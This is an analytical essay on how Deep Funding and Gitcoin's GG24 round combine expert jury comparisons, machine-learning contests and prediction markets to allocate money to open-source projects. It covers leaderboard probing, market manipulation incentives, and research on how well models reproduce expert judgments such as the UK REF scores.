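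A language model can supply as many comparisons as anyone wants. To produce the starting weights for dependencies, Niemerg had a model make about five comparisons per dependency, as he describes in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. For a project with 70 dependencies, that is roughly 350 of the 2,415 possible pairs, which is almost certainly enough to link them all. He then fitted the answers with Huber loss. The instructions allowed multipliers of up to 10,000 and told the model to consider five things:

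- how much of the project's function relies on the dependency
- what breaks if it disappears
- how hard it would be to replace
- how much work the project would have had to do without it
- how much of the job the dependency does, compared with the project's own code

Niemerg worked out these criteria himself from first principles. They are sensible, but they solve the shortage of comparisons by using a machine's judgment where the experts' is missing, whereas a learned evaluator is supposed to extend their judgment.

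### Estimating what no juror has judged

Model builders extend expert judgments by describing every candidate with features, which are facts a program can collect, such as how many source files import a package or how many people contribute to it. They fit a formula that predicts the jury's weights from the features of the judged candidates, then apply it to the rest. This works only if the features at least partly reflect the jurors' reasons and the same reasons apply to candidates the jurors never saw.

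GG24's dependency contest severely tested both conditions. Contestants had to fill in 3,677 weights for the dependencies of 83 projects, but the 162 published jury answers covered only three projects, Prysm, Hardhat (a toolkit for developers) and Checkpointz (a small tool that helps new nodes join the network). None of the three is mainly a Rust project, although Rust is the most common language in the round, with 25 of its 98 projects.

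The contestant who trained a model made of small decision trees on these rows tested it in two ways, described in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The contestant first hid a random fifth of the rows at a time and predicted them from the rest, with an average error of 0.0029 per dependency. The contestant then hid one whole project at a time and predicted it from the other two. The average error rose to 0.0151, with errors of 0.0075 for Hardhat, 0.0109 for Prysm and 0.0269 for Checkpointz.

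These average errors look small only because each project's money is divided among many dependencies. Multiplying the average error by the number of dependencies and halving the result gives the share of the money the model put in the wrong place. In the first test, the model misplaced about 8% of a project's dependency money. In the second, it misplaced 26% for Hardhat, 31% for Checkpointz and 38% for Prysm. The second test is the relevant one because the other 80 projects had no published answers.

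Ash built a model with 22 features for the same contest. It misplaced about 18% of the money on the three projects used to fit it and about 19% on a project left out. It was much worse than the decision trees at filling gaps within a known project, but better on a new one. A likely reason is that the trees had enough freedom to learn peculiarities of the three projects, while Ash's model did not. The 19% is probably too low, because Ash adjusted the features after studying mistakes on these three projects, for example by raising the importance of testing packages in developer tools such as Hardhat. Even a project left out of the final fit had therefore already influenced the model.

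Anas calculated the error of the AI's uncorrected starting weights on the same 162 rows. The total was 1.037, which means about 17% of each project's money was misplaced. If the contestants measured their errors in the same way, the decision trees made the AI's weights worse for projects they hadn't seen. The starting weights have an unfair advantage, since maintainers were looking at them when they gave their answers. But a funder apparently shouldn't apply a correction learned from two projects to 80 others.

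Ash's model made one of its largest errors on go-bip39, a package that Prysm uses to turn cryptographic keys into memorable words. The model gave it 0.07 of Prysm's dependency money, while the jury gave it 0.0002. The package is a cryptography library with few alternatives and close ties to Ethereum, all of which usually indicate importance. But none of the 22 features recorded that Prysm uses it only once, when someone sets up their keys, and never while the program is running. The AI may have suggested the 0.0002 and the maintainers left it unchanged, but the explanation for it makes sense either way. The model also gave Immer, a package that keeps track of changing data, only 0.04 of Hardhat's money, while the jury gave it 0.11. Language models had classified Immer as an easily replaceable utility, but much of Hardhat is built around it.

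### Does being widely used make a project important?

Anas used PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, to estimate importance from the dependency links among the 98 projects. It refines a simple count of dependents by giving a high score to projects that other high-scoring projects depend on. The scores had a rank correlation of −0.13 with the jury's weights, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 exactly reversed ones.

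The correlation of −0.13 between PageRank and jurors' ratings is strong evidence against using PageRank as a substitute for jurors. It is too weak to support Anas's conclusion that centrality in the dependency graph measures the opposite of importance, because with no more than 98 projects, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance when there is no relationship. Anas has a good explanation for why PageRank fails. Jurors gave the most to the programs that run the network and to its specifications, which are end products that other software rarely imports. They rated the cryptography library blst only moderately, although 26 of the 98 projects depend on it.

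Another contestant, Hafeez Ullah Qureshi, found PageRank among the most informative features, but Qureshi's model learned from reference weights supplied with the contest, not from jurors' comparisons. A different entrant in the thread suspected that those weights came from a PageRank-like calculation. If so, Qureshi's finding shows only that PageRank predicts the results of a similar calculation.

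Other features did better on the main projects, but not well enough to replace comparisons. Anas's best model used features that included stars, forks, size, age and a project's role. When it predicted each project from the others, its total error was 0.477, equivalent to misplacing 24% of the money. Ash reduced the misplaced share to about 12% before the comparisons were released, mainly by asking a language model for a percentage of the fund instead of a rating out of 100. Ash still didn't trust the language model's figures as final weights, because it often correctly identified why a project mattered but got the amount wrong.

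Two entries in the trial had similar problems. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez reports that he converted projects' descriptions into numbers and trained a model on them, but it did not generalise well to new data. He blamed the small number of comparisons. Another entrant used a neural network that let each project's score depend on the projects jurors had compared it with. It made the provisional top ten but earned nothing when entries were scored against the final answers.

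### How the money and the errors travel

Payments come from multiplying the weights along the graph. What a dependency receives through one project is

pool × project's weight × (1 − originality score) × dependency's weight

In an example from *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, go-ethereum has a weight of 0.1 and an originality score of 80%, which leaves $7,000 for its dependencies. A dependency with a weight of 0.2 would get $1,400. A package that several projects use receives a payment through each of them. When the organisers published their update, the actual amounts looked likely to be lower, because the market gave go-ethereum only 3.1% of the pool, or $10,850.

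A project's listed dependencies always split everything it passes on, so a package missing from the list loses its share to the others. Maintainers told Yeung and colleagues that some of their core dependencies were missing. Yeung and colleagues also describe a more general graph with a separate slot for unknown dependencies, which would at least make the gap visible.

Small changes in the originality score have a large effect on how much money dependencies receive. Lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.7 costs the project an eighth of its money but raises the amount for its dependencies by half. GG24 jurors gave few of these scores, and contestants could see published jury values for only 16 of the 98 projects. *Field Notebook*, a contestant's write-up, found that the starting estimates supplied with the contest averaged 0.51, whereas the jury's scores averaged about 0.77 on the projects that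 counted towards the leaderboard. A project passes on 49% of its money at 0.51 but only 23% at 0.77, so using the starting estimates uncorrected would have more than doubled what dependencies received.

Raising all the estimates to an average of 0.77, without changing their order, cut the average error from about 0.29 to 0.14. In an attempt to improve the order as well, four AI agents rated the projects against the contest's definition of originality, but the error was higher, at 0.18. Even an error of 0.14 makes a large difference to dependencies. A project with a true originality of 0.8 should pass on 20% of its money to them, but an error of that size makes it pass on 6% or 34% instead.

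*Field Notebook* also reports that stars, forks, age and size have almost no correlation with originality. The jury's scores were hidden then, so it used the starting estimates of originality, which it criticises for underrating original work. It is still unclear whether those features would predict the jury's scores.

Errors at the three levels multiply. If a model sets a project's weight at 0.12 instead of 0.1, its originality at 0.7 instead of 0.8, and a dependency's weight at 0.24 instead of 0.2, the dependency that should get $1,400 gets $3,024, more than twice the correct amount. Each of these errors is modest by the standards of these contests. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.

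Random errors tend to average out for a package used by many projects, because its total comes from many separate estimates. Systematic errors don't average out, so if a model overrates anything that looks like an important cryptography library, as Ash's did with go-bip39, such a package will receive too much money through every project that uses it.

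## Choosing the model that allocates the money

When several builders each submit a full set of weights, the funder needs a rule for turning them into one allocation. The funder can use the entry that best matches the jury, blend several entries, or run a prediction market in which builders bet on the jury's answers and the final prices become the weights. Deep Funding started with the best-matching entry and moved to a prediction market. Its organisers have not described trying a blend.

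### A winner, a blend or a market

Choosing the model with the best score is easy to understand and check, but a tiny difference in score can change every payment, and much of that difference may be luck. If 30 equally good entries had independent random errors in their scores, the winner would look about two standard deviations better than it really was. Real entries share data and methods, so the effect is smaller.

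A blend keeps some of what the losing entries got right. On Deep Funding's logarithmic scale, a project's blended score is

x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₖxₖ

where x₁ to xₖ are the scores from *k* entries, and a₁ to aₖ are shares that add up to 1. The organisers would choose the shares that give the lowest error against the jury. Suppose a juror says that project A deserves four times as much as B, while one model says twice as much and another says eight times. Each model is wrong by a factor of two, but an equal blend gives exactly four. If the models had said eight and 16, no blend could have beaten the first model on its own.

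The share each model gets in a mix matters a lot. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes two models, and an equal mix of them, that an entrant called bobsloki submitted to GG24's contest on originality scores. The models had average errors of 0.180 and 0.031, and the mix had an error of 0.097. An equal mix's error can never exceed the average of the two models' errors, but this one was about three times the better model's. Fitting the shares to jury answers would have put nearly all the weight on the better model. But with 30 entries and a few hundred comparisons, fitting can reward lucky entries much as a contest does, so the organisers would need a separate set of answers to test the result.

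An exact copy of an entry doesn't change a fitted blend, because the two entries split one share, but it does affect the rewards. If prizes follow the shares, the copier can take half of the original builder's prize. If prizes depend on how much worse the blend gets without an entry, both builders earn nothing, because removing either entry leaves the blend unchanged.

A prediction market pays builders for being right about particular projects. GG24's market runs on a platform called Seer. Under the design Yeung and colleagues describe, a trader can exchange one dollar for a set of 98 tokens, one per project. Once the jury's answers are in, each token pays its project's jury weight in dollars, so the whole set pays one dollar. At the time of the organisers' status update, the token for Foundry, a toolkit for developers, had the highest price at 3.3 cents. A trader who expected the jury to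 give Foundry 5% could buy tokens at that price and expect to make 1.7 cents on each. Such purchases would push the price towards 5 cents.

Traders can limit their bets to projects they know, whereas a contest entry has to cover every project. Ten accounts betting $10 each earn no more than one account betting $100, so traders gain nothing by splitting a bet across accounts. Yeung and colleagues also argue that prices may be more accurate than the jury. They reason that traders who don't know who the jurors are can't predict the jurors' biases, so they do best by betting on each project's true weight.

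That argument only covers biases that traders can't foresee. Past comparisons are public, and several GG24 contestants worked out from the scores that jurors were generous about originality. If the next jury will probably share a preference with the last one, a trader makes money by copying it.

Somebody also has to supply liquidity, the tokens and cash that traders trade against. Trades barely move prices if there is too much liquidity, and prices swing wildly if there is too little. The organisers acknowledge in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that the amount of liquidity influences the final weights too much, and they want to try other designs. Gasquez adds that entering early can matter more than having a good model, since the first trader to notice an obvious mistake makes most of the profit from correcting it.

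### What the rounds have produced

The winning weights from the trial's 30-entry contest became a public list on Drips, a platform for splitting payments among software projects. The list shows how money sent to it would be divided, but the only donations it displays are 5 USDC and 5 CRV, two cryptocurrencies, worth a few dollars in total. According to Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, the weights came from Gasquez's tool Arbitron. The next round, GG24, reused the winning model, so any luck in that one contest carried over.

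Traders staked over $10,000 in the parallel market. The organisers supplied about $44,000 of liquidity and got back about $38,000. They regard the $6,000 loss as the cost of the information, assuming that the market's prices ended up closer to the jury's judgments than they began. Of the ten model builders who received a trading subsidy, five made a profit and three lost a little. Traders' profits are a poor measure of how accurate the prices were, though the organisers call these results good news. To choose between the two methods, a funder would need the market's prices and the winner's weights tested on the same held-out judgments, and the organisers' update does not include this comparison.

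GG24 offers some indirect evidence. Ash submitted the market's prices as a contest entry for the main projects. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* reports that this entry had a total error of 0.3879 on the public leaderboard, equivalent to about 19% of the money going to the wrong projects. Ash's best entry before the organisers released any answers did better, at about 13%. The comparison is unfair to the market, because Ash had months of leaderboard feedback, while the market had few trades and its prices had hardly moved from their opening values.

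An earlier experiment tested whether models could forecast a funding round before it happened. In 2025, Gitcoin gave builders 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million would be divided in its GG23 round, and offered $10,000 in prizes for the predictions. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports 11 valid entries. Gasquez won with an error of 0.016, the next two entries scored 0.0173 and 0.018, and the worst scored 0.034. An executive at Pond, the company that hosts the contests, estimated that random guessing would give about 0.04. The retrospective doesn't compare the entries with a simple forecast that repeats each project's earlier results, which would have been a more demanding test.

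These models predicted the round's funding results, not expert judgments, so the challenge provides little evidence about whether models can predict a jury's decisions. Organisers could still use such models to detect manipulation, by investigating any project that receives far more than every model predicted. One organiser also suggested that the winning model could correct a round in which a popular but ineffective project did well. That seems unlikely. Important features included a project's number of contributors and the amount each had given in past rounds, and a model that relies on past donations will usually favour the same popular projects.

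As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published a final allocation or payment record for GG24. At the prices in their status update, Foundry would receive $11,550 of the $350,000, more than any other project, before passing on a share to its dependencies.

### Winning without predicting well

The simplest way for a builder to improve their odds in a contest is to enter many times. Among 30 equally good entries, each has about a 3% chance of winning. A builder who submits ten versions against the other 29 entries has about a 26% chance, even if none of the ten predicts any better. Near-copies tend to win or lose together, so the advantage is smaller unless the builder deliberately varies the parts they are least sure about.

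In the trial, a team called Omniacs created dummy accounts and tuned its entries to the leaderboard. The team said so openly, and a review committee gave it one of five $2,000 prizes for write-ups, awarded mainly for insight rather than accuracy. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one reviewer comments that the team's account could help the community improve later contests. Paying people to explain how they gamed a contest seems worth the money, provided their entries don't set anyone's funding.

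Trading subsidies can bring the duplicate problem back into a market. Seer lets subsidised traders keep their profits, but if they lose money they return only what is left. Suppose a trader obtains $200 for each of two accounts, then uses one to bet that a project's originality is above 0.5 and the other to bet that it is below, with each token costing 50 cents. If the jury scores the project's originality at 0.8, the first account's tokens are worth $320 and the second's $80. The trader keeps the $120 profit, and Seer bears the $120 loss. Seer gives the subsidies to people who have already performed well, which makes this harder but not impossible.

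Leaderboards give builders another way to win, because every score reveals something about the hidden answers. The originality contest shows how much. Its score was the average absolute difference between an entry's numbers and the jury's. Bobsloki pointed out that an entry of all zeros scored 0.7688, which has to be the jury's average. According to another entrant, Momin, the public score covered exactly 16 projects. Changing one project's entry from 0 to 1 would then change the score by

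(1 − 2*o*) / 16

where *o* is the jury's answer for that project. If the score falls by 0.0375, the answer is 0.8. If it doesn't change at all, the project almost certainly isn't one of the 16. Someone could recover every public answer with 99 entries, without knowing anything about software.

Contestants used more efficient versions of this method. Duemelin used the known scores of 25 earlier entries to calculate the answers that would explain them. Duemelin's two entries based on that calculation had errors of 0.030 and 0.040, compared with 0.151 for one that used no leaderboard information. The scores contained no information about the other 82 projects.

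The contest on dependencies had an even narrower public test, which scored entries on just three of 83 projects, Prysm, Hardhat and Checkpointz. An entrant called James had held first place for several days with a score of 0.1637 (lower is better). Shortly before the original deadline of 19 May 2026, the organisers extended the contest and released the answers for all three projects. James objected that "everybody who wants can get a perfect score." Anas copied the released weights and found that they would have scored exactly zero but for rounding in the file.

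After about a month and more than 50 submissions, Ash's scores were stuck at around 0.27. Ash then used the newly released answers to build the 22-feature model, which scored 0.3600. After studying its mistakes, Ash asked language models to allocate the weights directly and reached 0.0753. But the instructions for Prysm included the jury's answers, about 0.20 for each of three named packages and about 0.0002 for go-bip39. Ash tried several language models and preferred one that returned 0.20 for each of the three packages over one that returned 0.154.

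The language model was mostly repeating numbers from the prompt, although Ash describes it as reaching its allocations independently. The first version to score 0.0753 kept the old model's weights for 80 projects, 96% of the total, yet its score improved by 79%. Ash then changed those 80 weights in a second version, and the public score was still 0.0753. No held-out score for either version appears to be public.

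On the main projects, a contestant called Achankun spent three months and dozens of submissions reducing an error of 0.4297 to 0.2555. On 3 June 2026, the organisers released jury weights for 50 of the 98 projects. Achankun copied them, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing and moved into first place with an error of about 0.00000000005. Another contestant, wizofoz09, kept the correct ratios among the 50 and made real estimates for the other 48, but ranked only third. The public score apparently ignored how much an entry gave to the other 48.

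That omission would be expensive if Achankun's entry decided the payments. If the 48 projects together deserved 20% of the pool, the entry would misallocate that 20%, or $70,000 in GG24, despite its nearly perfect score.

### Testing on answers nobody has seen

The usual defence is to keep some jury answers secret until builders can no longer change their entries. In the trial, the organisers based the final ranking on comparisons that contestants had not seen, probably about 221 of the 628 in the public file. This exposed at least some overfitting. The team from Bhutan fitted its weights to the public test answers as well as the training data and briefly led the leaderboard, but a reviewer later wrote that it "didn't achieve great results."

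Ash's entry in the trial had an error of 6.46 on the secret comparisons, equivalent to missing a juror's multiplier by a factor of almost 13. The best possible fit to the public comparisons missed by a factor of nearly eight. Some of the difference may come from the particular comparisons in each set, but a model nearly always scores better on the answers its builder used to fit or tune it than on new ones.

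The organisers must also divide the jurors' answers fairly between training and test data. The Bhutan team noticed that one juror's comparisons were split 80/20 between the two and another's about evenly, although the contest's rules promised the same proportions for every juror. With so few jurors, such differences can change which entry wins. The team said a credibly neutral contest shouldn't leave room for suspicion that the split was chosen to help a contestant, though it did not accuse anyone of doing this.

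It is better to test entries with new judgments about projects for which builders have received no scores. In the dependency contest, that would mean ranking entries on some of the 80 projects whose answers had never been public. New judgments about projects that contestants already know are not enough. Duemelin expected errors of 0.019 and 0.031 for the two leaderboard-based entries, but both were about 0.01 higher, which Duemelin attributed to new jurors who had joined between May and June. The two entries were still far more accurate than the one built without leaderboard information, because the new jurors mostly agreed with the old ones about the same projects.

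Organisers can also make the leaderboard less informative. Rounding scores to two decimal places helps little, because in the originality contest, changing one project at a time would still reveal each answer to within 0.08. A stricter leaderboard would update a builder's score only when a new entry beats their previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 0.05, someone starting from all zeros would learn nothing about a single project unless the jury had scored it at 0.9 or more. Limiting the number of entries would also help, if people can't open extra accounts.

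These measures also hurt honest builders, who can no longer tell whether a small change was an improvement. In GG24, Omniacs had ChatGPT and Grok search for better weights, using the leaderboard as feedback. When an AI agent can produce hundreds of plausible entries in a day, organisers should assume that somebody will extract whatever information the leaderboard reveals.

Releasing answers can still be useful. Ash's feature model depended on them, and contestants used the released comparisons to fit weights for 59 main projects. But once a project's answers are public, that project should stop counting towards the ranking.

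### Does manipulation only enrich honest traders?

The GG24 organisers claim that attempts to manipulate the market make it more resilient by increasing honest traders' profits. In their example, the jury will give a project an originality score of 0.8, but the project buys tokens until the market price reaches 1, hoping to keep all its money. When the jury's answer arrives, each token pays 80 cents. The project loses up to 20 cents per token, and the traders who bet against it make money.

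The example leaves out the grant. A project with 3.1% of the $350,000 pool has $10,850 to divide between itself and its dependencies. Raising its originality from 0.8 to 1 lets it keep another $2,170. If it pays an average of 90 cents for tokens worth 80 cents, it can buy 21,700 of them, for about $19,500, before its trading loss cancels that gain. A reviewer of the trial similarly warned that a market is open to gaming if people can spend money to change the weights that determine their own payments.

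The incentive is larger when a project manipulates its weight in the whole pool. Suppose the jury will give the project 1% and it pushes its market price up to 3%. The extra two percentage points are worth $7,000. If the project pays about 2 cents on average for tokens that end up worth 1 cent, it loses half of what it spends.

| Spent on tokens | Trading loss | Extra funding | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
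| $1,500 | $750 | $7,000 | gains $6,250 |
| $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,000 | gains $4,500 |
| $14,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 | breaks even |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | $7,000 | loses $8,000 |

How much the project would have to spend depends on the liquidity and on how many traders bet against it. Neither seems to have been a serious obstacle when the organisers published their update. By then, model builders had placed about $1,500 in trades across the whole round. The trial's liquidity, divided evenly among its 45 projects, would have come to less than $1,000 each.

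Honest traders also have little reason to push an inflated price back down. A trader who owns none of the overpriced tokens can buy a full set for $1, sell the inflated token for 3 cents and keep the rest, which the trader expects to pay 99 cents. That ties up 97 cents until the round ends and makes 2 cents, a return of about 2%. If the manipulator buys 75,000 tokens for $1,500, traders who supply them all this way tie up $73,500 to make $750. They also risk a loss if the jury likes the project more than they expected, and jurors disagree often enough that many traders would reasonably decline.

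In general, the manipulator loses money overall only if

*N*(*p* − *ŵ*) > *F* × *d*

where *N* is the number of tokens bought, *p* is their average price, *ŵ* is the jury's weight, *F* is the size of the fund and *d* is the increase in the project's final weight. The organisers' claim therefore holds when honest traders have enough money to absorb large purchases and enough confidence in the jury's answer to use it. The final price then barely moves, so *d* is close to zero and the manipulator has bought overpriced tokens for nothing. The trial's market was safer in this respect because the winning contest entry, not the market, determined how the money was divided.

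Traders also need time to respond. Gasquez warns that a project could buy just before prices become final. Averaging prices over several weeks would make this much more expensive, because the project would have to keep its price high for the whole period. Closing the market at a random time would also help. And if everybody expected evaluators to use the override that Gitcoin allows against suspected manipulation, pushing up a project's price would bring no extra funding.

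Finally, the claim assumes that the manipulator can't influence the jury. In the dependency market, a maintainer could buy tokens for a favoured package and then give it a high weight as a juror. If the organisers accepted that answer, the maintainer would profit on the tokens, and the honest traders who had bet against them would lose.

### Could the comparisons set the weights directly?

Gasquez objects that the organisers could skip the market and pay out directly on the comparisons. The way the top-level market pays traders strengthens this objection. Each token pays its project's jury weight, so the organisers have to calculate a jury weight for every project anyway, but they then divide the fund according to the market's prices.

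The organisers don't appear to have answered Gasquez directly. The closest thing to a reply is in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, where Niemerg gives two reasons for using markets. The first is that they need fewer judgments, because traders will move prices in every market even if the jury settles only some of them. This is a good reason to use markets for dependencies, but it doesn't apply to the single market that covers all 98 main projects.

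Niemerg's second reason is that a crowd of traders may predict the jury better than any one model. That could justify a top-level market too, if traders know things that a small sample of comparisons misses, such as how much funding is deserved by the 39 projects that GG24's released comparisons leave out. But GG24's market had too little trading for its prices to reflect much of what a crowd knows.

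The $25,000 that Gitcoin set aside for Pond's contest might also do more good if the organisers used it to pay experts for judgments. At $100 an hour and ten minutes per comparison, it would pay for 1,500 comparisons, about three times as many evaluations as GG24 had collected by the status update. Each main project would appear in about 30 of them, which should make a direct fit far less dependent on any one juror. Some experts may be too busy even at that rate, so the organisers would have to try this on a small scale first.

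They could test Gasquez's proposal with data they already expect to have. After the round, they could fit weights directly to most of the comparisons, then check how well those weights, the market's prices and the winning contest entry match the remaining comparisons. If the market's prices don't match best, it is hard to see why the market should decide how the main projects share the money.

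## How closely models match experts, and what they copy

Contests and markets both reward models for agreeing with the jury, but a model of an expert is often more accurate than the expert, as psychologists have known since the 1960s.

### Why a model can beat the judge it imitates

In Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), 29 clinical psychologists rated how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients seemed, working only from each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight for each score, without using the diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated.

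A formula has this advantage because it applies the psychologist's own weights the same way every time. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same patient differently on two occasions, and that variation can only make the ratings less accurate. Goldberg's formulas also needed little data. When he fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

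The improvement was small, however. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their formulas. Psychologists explain such results with the lens model equation:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula could predict the outcomes from the available facts.
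- *R*ₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge. It falls when the judge is inconsistent or combines the facts in a more complicated way.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it shows how close the judge's weights are to the best ones.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge knows something useful that a linear formula misses.

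Replacing the judge with the formula sets *R*ₛ to 1, which removes the second half of the equation and leaves an accuracy of *G* × *R*ₑ. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The first half of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to 0.05, and their sum is close to the measured accuracy of 0.28. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by 0.07, while knowledge that the formula lacked raised it by only 0.05.

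Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, and a formula fitted to it had 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove. A funder that can have many experts judge every case should therefore not expect a model to improve on them. Deep Funding differs because most of the pairs its jurors compared were seen by only one juror.

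### Are the experts' weights worth copying?

A formula might also outperform experts just because it is consistent, whatever weights it uses. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) tested this by comparing models of judges with formulas whose weights were random, except that each fact counted in the right direction. The table shows average correlations with the true outcomes in five sets of judgments. The last column shows the correlations for formulas fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

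| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Success of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
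| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The fourth row comes from a study of graduate admissions that Dawes published in 1971. The psychology department at the University of Oregon had admitted 111 students, and its staff later rated how well they were doing. The admissions committee's original opinions had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, though Dawes could use only 23 students for this figure because of a change of scale. The correlation was 0.48 for a sum that gave equal weight to a student's test score, college grades and the selectivity of their college. Every student in the study had been admitted, so the results don't show how well either method would have ranked the applicants the committee rejected.

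Random weights did about as well as the models of judges, and equal weights did better in every row. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. If the same is true of funding, a learned evaluator may gain little from the fine detail of its experts' judgments. Funders could check this with little effort by asking experts to name a handful of relevant facts, weighting them equally and comparing the result with the learned evaluator's. But they would need a later outcome to compare both against, and Deep Funding has none.

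Later studies confirm that models of judges are usually more accurate than the judges themselves. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks (249 in the version published in 2008). On average, accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of them. The 0.64 is the product *G* × *R*ₑ rather than the result of a test on new cases, so it is probably a little too high.

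The models' advantage was larger when judges were inexperienced and when experimenters gave them the facts. In tasks with more than three facts, judges who had to find or assess the facts themselves had an average accuracy of 0.62, against 0.46 for those who were given them. A juror reading summaries of unfamiliar projects resembles the judges who were given the facts, so we might expect a model to improve more on the juror than on a maintainer who knows a project's code.

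Funders should probably expect less improvement than these averages suggest, because how much funding a project deserves is a very subjective outcome. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found that models of judges did better when the outcome was objective than when it was subjective or a test score.

### The UK experiment

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses universities' research, and its results affect their funding. Expert panels in 34 fields score the research from one star to four. *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models could reproduce the panels' provisional scores from the 2021 exercise for 84,966 journal articles published from 2014 to 2018. The study merged the scores into three levels, counting everything up to two stars as one level because none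 of it earns funding.

The models could use 1,000 pieces of information about each article, including citations, the number of authors and countries, the authors' track records, the journal's name and citation rate, and words and short phrases from the title and abstract. The researchers tried 32 machine-learning methods. In each field, they trained the models on half of the articles and used them to predict the scores of the other half.

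In the best case, the model's prediction matched the panel's score 72% of the time. Always guessing the most common score would have been right about 52% of the time. The model therefore made 42% fewer mistakes than this baseline, a result reported as "42% above the baseline". Seven fields reached at least 30% by this measure, six in health and the physical or life sciences and one in economics. In the arts and humanities and most social sciences, the models did little or no better than the baseline.

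The correlation between predicted and actual article scores was 0.56 in clinical medicine, 0.27 in engineering, 0.10 in law and 0.03 in art and design. More data would not necessarily raise these correlations, since engineering had the most articles.

Expert scores are not perfectly repeatable either. Panels may score the same article more than once when different authors submit it. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022), a report to the funding bodies, roughly estimates that separate scores from the same panel agree 86% of the time. The best model still fell well short of that. Panels from two different fields agree only about 54% of the time, so what counts as the right answer depends heavily on which experts a funder asks.

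### Why small institutions bear more of the error

REF funding goes to universities, not to individual articles, so some errors in article scores cancel out. For clinical medicine, the correlation between universities' predicted and actual total scores was 0.998. A university's total depends largely on how many articles it submitted, which inflates this correlation. For average scores per article, the correlation was 0.895 in clinical medicine and 0.664 in mathematics.

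A rough calculation shows how a model's average score for a university becomes more accurate as the number of articles grows. Suppose the model is right 72% of the time, and half its mistakes are three-star articles scored as four and half are the reverse. In the researchers' funding calculation, a four-star article counts as 1 and a three-star article as 0.25. If half of the university's articles deserve each score, the correct average is 0.625. The model's average would typically be off by about 0.13, or 20%, if it scored 10 articles, and by about 0.02, or 3%, if it scored 400.

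The experiment's results have the same pattern. On the articles whose scores the models predicted, small submissions gained or lost up to 25%, and submissions of more than 250 articles up to 6%. Panels would still have scored about two thirds of all articles, including the most recent ones, so the overall changes would be up to 8% for small submissions and 2% for large ones. Even a change of around 2% can be worth several salaries.

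Some errors don't average out, however many articles are combined. Four stars is the top score, so a model can score a four-star article too low but never too high. As a result, universities with many top articles tended to lose money to those with few. Thelwall and colleagues called the changes "much too large to be acceptable" and recommended that the funding bodies not yet use predictions to help decide scores.

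They also tested a more cautious method, in which panels scored articles in batches and the model scored only those it could predict with about 85% accuracy. The model would have scored just 3,688 articles, saving the work of about 25 of the roughly 1,000 panel members.

In the most predictable fields, however, large universities' results changed less when a model scored half of the articles than when the panel scored half and the researchers doubled the result. If a funder can judge only half of its cases, scoring the rest with a model may be better than extrapolating from that half, provided that the field is predictable and the recipients are large. Deep Funding's recipients are individual projects and packages, so errors are less likely to cancel out.

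### What language models have added since 2022

That experiment came just before ChatGPT. Researchers have since asked general language models to score articles, usually by giving them the REF's instructions to reviewers along with the article's title and abstract. This requires no training on expert scores, which would greatly help a funder that has few.

Testing these models is harder because the REF destroys the scores of individual articles. Most studies instead compare a model's scores with the average score of the department that submitted the article. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) points out that this makes correlations look weaker than they are. Using department averages, *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports average correlations of 0.285 for GPT-4o, 0.252 for its smaller version and 0.239 for Gemma 3, an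 open model from Google. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2022, when researchers had the individual scores.

Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, had better data but far less of it. They obtained a department's private ratings of 58 of its own articles and had three language models score each article 30 times. The models' average scores correlated moderately with the ratings, but the scores were bunched together. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read the articles as PDF files, 95% of its scores were exactly 3. Such scores may help rank articles, but a funder could not use them directly as allocation weights because nearly everyone would get the same amount.

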